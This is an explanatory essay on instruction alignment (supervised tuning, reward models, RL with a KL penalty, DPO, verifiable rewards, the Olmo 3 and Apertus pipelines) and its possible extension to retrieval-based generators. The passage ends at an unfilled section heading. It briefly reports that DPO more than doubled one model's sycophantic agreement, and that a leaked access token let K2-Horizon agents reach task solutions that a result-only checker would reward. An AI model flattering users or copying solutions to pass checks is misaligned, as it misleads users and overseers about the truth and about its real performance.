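# Instruction Alignment of Base Language Models and Its Extension to Retrieval-Based Generators

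## What is a base language model, and what does it mean to generate by retrieval?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. A *base model* is a language model at the end of its first and longest stage of training, when it has learned only to continue ordinary text. Developers usually train it further on examples of requests and good responses, and on judgements of which of two responses is better, until it does what a user asks. This further training, called *instruction alignment*, turns a base model into a chatbot. A *retrieval-based generator* is a model that draws some or all of its output from an external collection of text, which it searches while it writes. There is a lot of research on each topic, but very little on whether instruction alignment works for retrieval-based generators.

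### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word is often a single token, while longer German words are split into several. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, whether an answer, a translation or computer code, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

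The probabilities come from *pretraining*. A training program feeds the network text, most of it from the web, and at each position compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The text needs no labels. The network still learns a good deal from predicting it, because it cannot reliably complete "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic, or name the author of *A Room of One's Own* without some literary history.

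Pretraining does not teach a model to treat text as a request. When OpenAI's researchers prompted an early version of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer but sensible as a prediction, since such a line on a web page could easily belong to a list of similar lines. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting what would follow if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

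A base model can answer questions, but the user has to write the prompt so that the wanted answer is also the likely continuation. For example, if the prompt puts "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, "Charles" becomes a likely next token and "Darwin" a likely one after that. The web is full of question-and-answer lists, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and the model has learned their pattern. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes GPT-3 as a model that people could coax into performing tasks, although it was trained to do something else.

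### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a datastore

When an ordinary language model answers "Toronto" to the question "What is the capital city of Ontario?", it does so because pretraining on many pages about Canada gave it weights that make "Toronto" likely at that point. The model contains no sentence about Ontario that an engineer could find and edit. Knowledge held in this way is *parametric*. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) contrasts it with *non-parametric* memory, a body of text outside the model that the system can search when needed. The name is a little misleading, because models with such a memory have parameters too. Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) explain in *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models* that "nonparametric" refers to a capacity that grows with the data. Their simplest example is the decades-old n-gram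 model, which keeps a table of short word sequences from its corpus, so the table grows as text is added.

The external collection is called the *datastore*. It usually holds raw, unlabeled text with no database structure. Zettlemoyer's University of Washington lecture *Retrieval-augmented Language Models* gives its size as billions to trillions of tokens.

A datastore is easier to update than a model's weights. If Ontario moved its capital, the operator of a datastore could replace a few documents, while the owner of a purely parametric model would have to retrain or patch it. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes other advantages. Retrieval helps most with facts that pretraining text seldom mentions, gives readers a source to check, and lets a smaller model perform as well as a larger one. An operator can also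 delete a document from a datastore, whereas removing its contents from a model's weights is nearly impossible. Min and colleagues take advantage of this by training a model only on permissively licensed text and putting copyrighted text in the datastore, so that its owners can have it removed.

Asai and colleagues argue that retrieval-based models should replace parametric ones, which makes their account of retrieval's limited success more credible. They report that the gains are clearest on question answering and other tasks that depend on facts, and that existing systems struggle to find helpful text for many other tasks.

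Finding the right passage among millions takes a fast search. The older method scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The newer method uses a neural network, the encoder, to convert each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that act as the coordinates of a point in space. Training places texts with related meanings close together. The system computes the vectors for the whole datastore in advance, converts each query into a vector when it arrives, and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. It can therefore match a question about Ontario's capital to a passage about "the seat of the provincial government" even though the key words differ. A common measure of nearness is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Comparing the query with every stored vector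 would take too long at this scale, so most systems use an approximate search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for AI-Generated Content*, describe indexes that organise the vectors into trees, hash tables or graphs, so that the search examines only a small part of them.

### Where retrieval can enter

Once the system has found relevant material, it has to incorporate it into the output. Zhao and colleagues classify systems by where the material enters: in the prompt, in the hidden layers, in the next-token probabilities, or in place of some of the generation. Suppose the datastore contains an article with the sentence "Toronto is the capital city of Ontario", and a user asks the question above.

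The easiest place is the prompt. The system searches the datastore with the user's question, pastes the article's text in front of it, and has the model continue from there. "Toronto" now stands in the context, which makes it a far more likely next token. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in the usual sense of the term. It needs no access to the weights, so it works even with a model that its developer offers only as an online service. Some early systems were more elaborate. REALM, a 2020 model that fills in blanks in a text, searches 13 million passages of Wikipedia, runs once with each of the best matches, and averages the results:

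$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* a possible answer and *z* a retrieved passage. The first factor on the right is the weight of the passage, which depends on how well it matches the question, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. In the Ontario case, a search may well also return a passage about Ottawa, which is a city in Ontario and the capital of Canada, and a model that gave that passage too much weight would get the answer wrong. The main limit on this approach is the room that passages take up in the prompt. Each passage also adds to the cost of running the model.

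Retrieved text can also enter the model in its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the prompt and the output. RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues published in 2022, splits its input into chunks and retrieves passages for each. An encoder turns the passages into vectors, and an extra attention step inside the network combines them with the model's own vectors for the input. The prompt never contains the word "Toronto", but the article still affects the next-token probabilities. This design can handle many passages at once, and Borgeaud and colleagues used it with a datastore of 1.8 trillion tokens. However, according to Asai and colleagues, it requires extensive changes to the architecture and further pretraining, so it can't simply be attached to a finished model.

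With either method the model still composes its answer token by token from its own vocabulary. A *nearest-neighbour language model*, or kNN-LM, intervenes later, in the next-token distribution. Its datastore has one entry for every token in a corpus, made up of a vector for the text that came before the token and the token itself. Say the answer so far runs "The capital city of Ontario is". The system computes a vector for these words, finds the stored contexts closest to it, and checks which tokens followed them. If most were "Toronto", the retrieved distribution puts most of its probability there. The system then mixes this distribution with the language model's own, in a formula that Zettlemoyer gives as

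$$P_{k\text{NN-LM}}(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\, P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x)$$

The *mixing weight* λ is the weight given to the retrieved distribution. For example, suppose the language model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.5, the retrieved distribution gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.25. The mixture then gives it 0.6. The standard version mixes the two distributions at every token. It also requires a very large index, since a corpus of a billion tokens needs a billion vectors.

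Retrieval can, finally, supply the units of output themselves. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval is Accurate Generation*, start from the observation that ordinary next-token prediction is already a kind of vector matching:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{\exp\big(E_p(x_{<i}) \cdot E_c(x_i)\big)}{\sum_{x' \in V} \exp\big(E_p(x_{<i}) \cdot E_c(x')\big)}$$

The function $E_p$ turns the text so far into a vector, and $E_c$ does the same for a candidate token. The inner product of the two vectors is the candidate's score, and the rest of the formula converts the scores for the whole vocabulary *V* into probabilities. In an ordinary model, $E_p$ is a deep network, while $E_c$ is a table with one fixed vector for each token. Cao and colleagues use a deep network for the candidates too, and add about 137 million phrases from Wikipedia to the list of candidates, each with a vector that reflects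 the sentence around it. The model then chooses its next words by searching the index of phrases. After "The capital city of Ontario is", such a *phrase-retrieval generator* might select "the city of Toronto" in a single step, and a reader could trace those words to the article they came from. Single tokens stay on the list for places where no phrase fits.

Asai and colleagues put nearest-neighbour models and phrase-retrieval generators in one category because both use retrieval at the output. For alignment, it seems better to separate them. Setting λ to zero in a nearest-neighbour model restores the original language model, along with any instruction alignment it has had. A phrase-retrieval generator has no equivalent setting. Learning to match phrases changes the weights of $E_p$, so the network differs from the original even with the phrases switched off.

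### Alignment as an open question

In an appendix on limitations, Cao and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and leave alignment and scaling the index to larger collections of text for future work. They define alignment as fine-tuning a model to follow human instructions, and consider it important for making language models "universally useful", but they had not tried it. Their experiments had the model continue passages from a test collection and choose between ready-made answers by their probability, but never tested its responses to written requests. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a base model as one that has been pretrained but not aligned. By that definition, theirs is still a base model, though an unusual one.

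In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreement with what the user intends, and observe that making a model bigger does not by itself bring this about. This meaning is narrower than the one in most writing about AI safety, where alignment tends to mean giving an AI system good values or goals. OpenAI acknowledged that the training fitted the models to the preferences of the people who labelled the data and the researchers who instructed them, and did not guarantee that the models would match the preferences of any wider group. The company also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse, since some instructions are harmful.

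"Universally useful" is best read as meaning that the model can carry out many kinds of task on request, including kinds that its training did not cover. Min and colleagues class instruction tuning, the part of alignment that uses example responses, with methods that train on one collection of tasks and test on others. Such tests are easy to get wrong because the tasks can overlap. Jurafsky and Martin mention a collection of 1,600 tasks in which 25 datasets all test whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 24 of these and testing on the other would show very little about whether a model can handle new kinds of task. A system that only answers questions about provincial capitals is not universally useful, however accurate it is. One that could also shorten a letter, translate it into French and suggest a politer ending would come closer.

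Following instructions is a demanding standard for retrieval, whose best results are on factual questions. A phrase index built from Wikipedia contains encyclopedia prose, hardly any of which was written in reply to a request. Because a phrase-retrieval generator can also produce single tokens, it can in principle give any response that an ordinary model can. But we can't determine from the architecture alone whether training on instructions would teach it when a phrase from the index serves the request and when to write the words itself.

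## How is a base model trained to follow instructions?

Developers worked out instruction alignment on ordinary models, which generate every token from their own vocabulary. They usually train the model first to imitate good responses, then on comparisons between better and worse ones, and finally on tasks whose results a program can check. The report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence for a family of models whose training data and code the Allen Institute for AI has released.

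### Imitating good responses

Instruction tuning needs requests paired with good responses. People wrote many of the early examples by hand, but developers now get a large share of them from other language models. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without first reasoning at length, Ettinger and colleagues collected 2,152,112 prompts. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another 137,000 set exact constraints on the response, and 228,000 taught the use of external tools. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) automates more of the work by having a model turn raw web pages into pairs, with each page serving as either the instruction or the response.

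A language model takes in a single string of tokens, so the software has to join each request to its response. It does this with a *chat template*, which marks the start of each turn with the speaker's role (operator, user or model) and also marks where the turn ends. Olmo 3 also has a role for tool output. A base model may have seen few or none of these markers. When Ettinger and colleagues tried reinforcement learning directly on their base model, plainly worded prompts worked far better than the standard template because the earlier training data had left out most special formatting.

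The training then minimises this loss, in which the logarithms, like all those below, are natural ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request in its template, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each token. Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss, summed over every position in every document (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). Instruction tuning commonly sums only over the response tokens. For example, the settings in *SPT* (2026) list the objective as "assistant only".

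Suppose the request is "What is the capital city of Ontario?" and the response is "Toronto" followed by the end-of-turn marker. If the model gives "Toronto" a probability of 0.2 and then gives the marker 0.05, the loss is 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6. Training raises both probabilities. The marker matters as much as the answer, because a base model may well answer one question and then write the next question in the list. The loss excludes the request, because including it would also teach the model to write users' questions.

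Imitation is limited because the loss treats every token of the example as correct, and the model gets no worse responses for comparison.

### Scoring responses with a reward model

Most people find it easier to say which of two letters is more polite than to write an ideal one, and preference datasets take advantage of this. Each entry has a prompt *x*, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The judges may be people, as in InstructGPT, or other models.

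The older way to use such data is to train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single number *r(x, y)* for a response. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the judges' choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

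Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice over all pairs.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change them. Direct preference optimisation later uses this fact. The formula also uses one set of rewards for all judges. If half of them want brief answers and half want detailed ones, the reward model will score the two kinds about equally, even though every judge has a preference.

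### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

With a reward model in place, the language model can learn from its own attempts. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The risk is that the reward model is only an approximation of the judges. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained one can greatly affect the result, and even a good one may give high scores to strange text unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the standard objective in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*:

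$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The average, $\mathbb{E}$, is over the prompts and the responses that the model in training writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, typically after instruction tuning. The difference between the two logarithms, or log-ratio, compares a response's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model. Its average over the current model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

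This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

To see why, solve the first equation for *r* and substitute the result into the objective. The expression in square brackets becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

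The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The second term, averaged over the model's responses, is β times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a rambling answer a probability of 0.04 and a clear one 0.02, and the clear one earns one more point of reward. With β = 0.5, the clear answer's probability relative to the rambling one rises by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from half as likely to 3.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the rambling answer has almost no chance of being generated.

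Nobody can compute this model directly, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of just 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead moves towards the optimum by sampling responses.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that uses the same solution but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts by expressing the reward in terms of the optimal model:

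$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This still contains the intractable *Z(x)*. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log *Z(x)* is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ gives a loss that a computer can evaluate:

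$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

If β = 0.1 and the log-ratio after some training is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, then the chosen response is about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the starting model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69.

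So a large change in the probabilities has reduced the loss only a little. With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20, leaving much less to gain from changing the model further. This is how β limits drift in DPO, which has no explicit penalty term.

A drawback of the loss is that it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was at the start, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.55.

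*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method performs as well as or better than existing reinforcement learning methods, with almost no tuning of the training settings. It leaves open how well a model trained this way handles unfamiliar prompts, compared with one that learned from an explicit reward model.

Ettinger and colleagues later adapted the DPO loss by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response and setting β to 5. This is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 when both responses have 50 tokens, and with β = 0.01 when both have 500.

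They also found a way to make the pairs without a judge. For many prompts, a model with 32 billion weights wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. An experiment on the reasoning version of Olmo 3 suggests that the contrast between the two responses is what helps. Further instruction tuning on the larger model's responses lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with one from the small model, raised it to 72.9 instead. The larger model's responses were apparently no longer good enough to imitate, but Olmo 3 could still learn from how they differed from much worse ones.

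However, training on the contrast between two models can have unintended effects. The larger model tends to write longer responses, so for chat the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning undue agreement with the user, more than doubled after DPO. The rate was lower after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged than after training only on the large-against-small pairs.

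### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't require a reward model or preference pairs because a program can check the result. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For Olmo 3, the math checker uses algebra software to compare the final answer with a reference answer. The code checker runs tests, and for precise instructions, functions verify each constraint, such as a required keyword. Open-ended chat has no such test, so another language model grades the responses from 0 to 1.

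To decide how much credit an attempt deserves, the software compares it with other attempts at the same prompt. In Olmo 3's version of this method, the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each attempt's reward gives an advantage of +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each failure. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group.

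The rewards can shape behaviour quite precisely. *K2-Horizon* (Institute of Foundation Models, November 2026) describes how the institute trained its K2-Horizon models. In one part of the training, the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for declining to answer. On such questions, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model has a better than one-in-four chance of being right.

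Neither Olmo 3 nor K2-Horizon keeps the KL penalty at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it allowed freer updates without destabilising training or causing over-optimisation. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours the starting model, so the exp(*r*/β) solution no longer describes the goal. Olmo 3's training instead limits how far the token probabilities can usefully move in a single update.

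A checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it checks only what its designers thought to include. During the training of K2-Horizon, the team gave its agents' test environments a GitHub access token that accidentally also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks. A checker that examines only the final result would have scored a copied solution as a success.

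### The Olmo 3 pipeline

The table follows the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct through all its stages, as Ettinger and colleagues describe them.

| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Further pretraining on selected text ("midtraining") | 100 billion tokens |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning with written-out reasoning | 2,268,468 examples |
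| Instruction tuning with direct answers | 2,152,112 prompts |
| DPO | 259,922 preference pairs |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly with checkable rewards | 171,950 prompts |

The two rounds of instruction tuning use about 49 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. Starting from the reasoning model raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 3.3 points in a test with an intermediate version, and the final model's answers remained short. Alignment takes a larger share of the calendar time. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, all the pretraining stages took about 47 days, and instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning took another nine. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating responses. For that model, the team used 20 machines to generate text and eight to update the weights, and the eight spent three quarters of their time waiting.

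The boundary between a base model and an aligned one is also not entirely sharp. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model has already seen examples of the behaviour that the later stages train.

Developers differ on the order of DPO and reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open release that goes from instruction tuning to DPO and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after both. Ettinger and colleagues have some evidence for their choice to use DPO before reinforcement learning. The average score was 74.1 with DPO between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed instruction tuning, although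 each figure comes from a single run.

K2-Horizon's largest model, with 375 billion weights, departs further from the usual sequence. Its developers began with reinforcement learning, training five copies for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They then merged the copies' weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and looked for remaining weaknesses before instruction tuning. This last stage used 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Olmo 3's midtraining. The smallest K2-Horizon model had no separate instruction-tuning stage.

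### What the training requires of a model

Despite their different orders, these pipelines depend on the same properties of the model. One is a computable probability for a whole response. An ordinary language model provides it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the model can calculate all of these in a single pass once the response is finished. Instruction tuning uses the negative logarithm of this product as its loss. DPO uses four response probabilities for every pair, one for each response under both the model being trained and the reference model. Reinforcement learning requires calculating how a change in the weights would alter the probability of the response that the model has just written. The probability is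 a single product because the software treats a response as one fixed sequence of tokens. If a model could produce the same sentence in several ways, the sentence's probability would be the sum of the probabilities of each way.

The training also needs parameters that gradients can reach. A gradient measures how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and every step of the calculation connecting the weight to the loss must be differentiable. In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from something with no gradient, such as a set of software tests, because the method only needs the gradient of the response's log-probability, which it multiplies by the advantage.

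The search-trained copy of K2-Horizon illustrates a limit of this training. The model consults live web search and an index of about 26 million Wikipedia passages, and roughly 84% of the text in a typical attempt is tool output. Training uses only the tokens the model wrote, so it can improve the model's queries and its use of the results, but no gradient passes into the index. This is enough for a model that reads what it retrieves, but it would be more restrictive for one whose output consists of retrieved text.

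Finally, these methods assume a fixed set of output actions. Krishnamurthy defines a language model over a fixed vocabulary, and most of the K2-Horizon models choose from the same 250,624 tokens at every step. The ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fair comparison only if both models distribute probability over the same options. Reinforcement learning often uses a similar ratio because the responses in a batch may come from a slightly older version of the model. K2-Horizon's training accepts responses up to five updates old and corrects for the difference between the old and new probabilities. Developers can extend a vocabulary, as the Olmo team did with special tokens for tool calls, but the vocabulary then stays fixed during training. A phrase-retrieval generator's candidates, however, can change whenever its operator adds a document.

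## What is the evidence that this training makes models broadly useful?

If instruction alignment makes a model broadly useful, the model should improve at kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. In 2021, two research teams tested this by tuning base models on many kinds of tasks and scoring them on others.

### Training on some tasks, testing on others

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into short requests. For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate copy of a Google base model with 137 billion weights on the other clusters, then tested the tuned model, called FLAN, on the cluster they had left out. When testing entailment,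 they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other.

The tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. With no worked examples in the prompt (*zero-shot*), FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. But FLAN's own base model is a better comparison, because GPT-3 was pretrained differently. FLAN beat the base model on most datasets, but on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that take the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph. This makes sense, since finishing a sentence is what a base model already does.

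To check whether practice at many tasks would produce these gains without instructions, Wei and colleagues tuned copies of the model on the same inputs and outputs, with the instructions removed or replaced by the dataset's name. Both versions did much worse on the held-out clusters. Training on more clusters generally helped, and the improvement had not levelled off at seven. However, models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at held-out tasks after tuning, perhaps because the training tasks used up their limited capacity.

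Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found gains in much smaller models. Their main model, T0, has 11 billion weights, and a version with 3 billion improved too. They held out four kinds of task at once, including entailment, and gave T0 and its base model identical prompts. T0 beat its base on every held-out dataset, and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. They suggest that their results may differ from FLAN's because T0's base had first learned to fill in blanks in text, which often works better than ordinary pretraining, and because their prompts were more varied. In one prompt, for example, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

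Google took this training further in 2022 with Flan-PaLM, in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) reports 1,836 training tasks and an average improvement of 9.4% across test tasks. So even Google's largest models could still improve. But the training data also included written-out reasoning, and a single average can't separate its effect from that of the instructions.

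A weakness of all these designs is that someone has to decide which tasks count as different. *Towards Large Language Models for Everyone* (Lin, 2024) addresses this by tuning a model on more than 1,500 tasks and reporting separate scores for new examples of familiar tasks, new tasks in familiar categories, and categories excluded from training. But even the excluded categories are made up of benchmark tasks, usually with short answers that a program can score. FLAN's instructions were typically one sentence long. Success on such tests is only weak evidence that a model could handle open-ended requests, such as writing a tactful letter to a landlord.

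### Asking people which response they prefer

In the InstructGPT experiments, Ouyang and colleagues used requests closer to everyday ones, the kind customers sent to OpenAI's service, and asked people to compare different models' responses. The raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The preferred model was smaller and had the same architecture, so neither size nor architecture can explain the result. At equal size, the raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time.

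Part of this lead came from the way people prompted GPT-3. When its prompt included a few examples of the wanted behaviour, InstructGPT's share fell from 85% to 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares correspond to leads of 1.73 and 0.90 points of reward, so the better prompt closed about half of the gap. Most users, however, don't include examples in their prompts.

The experiment provides little evidence about the small model's knowledge. A rater who has to choose between a direct answer and a list of similar questions will choose the direct answer, even if the model that produced the list has far more knowledge. The result also reflects the preferences of a particular group, as OpenAI acknowledged.

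### Scores after each stage

Developers of fully open models now release a copy of the model from each stage of training, which makes it easier to see what each stage contributes. Apertus 1.5 is a Swiss family of models with 8 billion or 70 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores below for the smaller model, which answered without first reasoning at length. The last stage trains the model to follow a published charter of principles.

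| Benchmark | Base | Instruction tuning | Then reinforcement learning | Then DPO | Then charter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact constraints on a response) | – | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a judge model) | – | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 28.1 | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.2 | 77.0 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
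| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 62.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| INCLUDE-44 (regional knowledge in many languages) | – | 56.9 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 56.9 |

The base scores come from a separate set of tests with different settings, so the first step in each row is only a rough guide. That set doesn't test instruction following, so there is no base score for the ability that alignment is most directly meant to teach. Instruction following still rose by about ten points after instruction tuning. Chat quality more than doubled, almost entirely through DPO and the charter training.

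The knowledge results are harder to interpret. MMLU rose by four points during DPO, which is unlikely to teach a model exam facts. In the 70B model, reinforcement learning shortened chat responses from 367 to 253 tokens on average, and DPO then lengthened them to as many as 495. Its MMLU score also fell and then rose, from 75.1 to 72.0 to 77.2. Many of the knowledge tests let a model reason before it answers, so it most likely used the extra length to work out answers from facts it already had. Scores on the regional questions in INCLUDE-44, where reasoning presumably helps less, hardly changed. Length can't fully explain the changes, because the 70B model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 75.2 to 66.7 during DPO.

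The difference between gains in reasoning and gains in knowledge is larger in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Instruct on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. It scored 12.7 after instruction tuning, 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its MMLU score went from 79.0 to 81.9 to 80.9, and its score on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, went from 23.7 to 28.5 to 25.0. Mathematics gained most, which is unsurprising given the checkable rewards.

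Xu and colleagues found smaller gains on six benchmarks that they had set aside and never consulted when choosing between versions. From instruction tuning to the final 8B model, the average score on these six rose by 3.5 points, compared with 7.7 on the tests that guided development. For the 70B model, the figures were 3.2 and 9.0. The comparison is a bit unfair because the six include no tests of chat, instruction following or tool use, where the gains were largest. Even so, more than half of the 8B model's gain on the six came from a single benchmark, AGIEval.

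Instruction following carries over imperfectly to new instructions. The final 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct scored 85.8 on IFEval, which its developers used during development, but only 32.3 on IFBench, which they held out. The gap may exist simply because IFBench is harder. Both scores rose during reinforcement learning, so the model did learn something it could apply to unfamiliar constraints.

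### How much of the gap comes from the format of the test?

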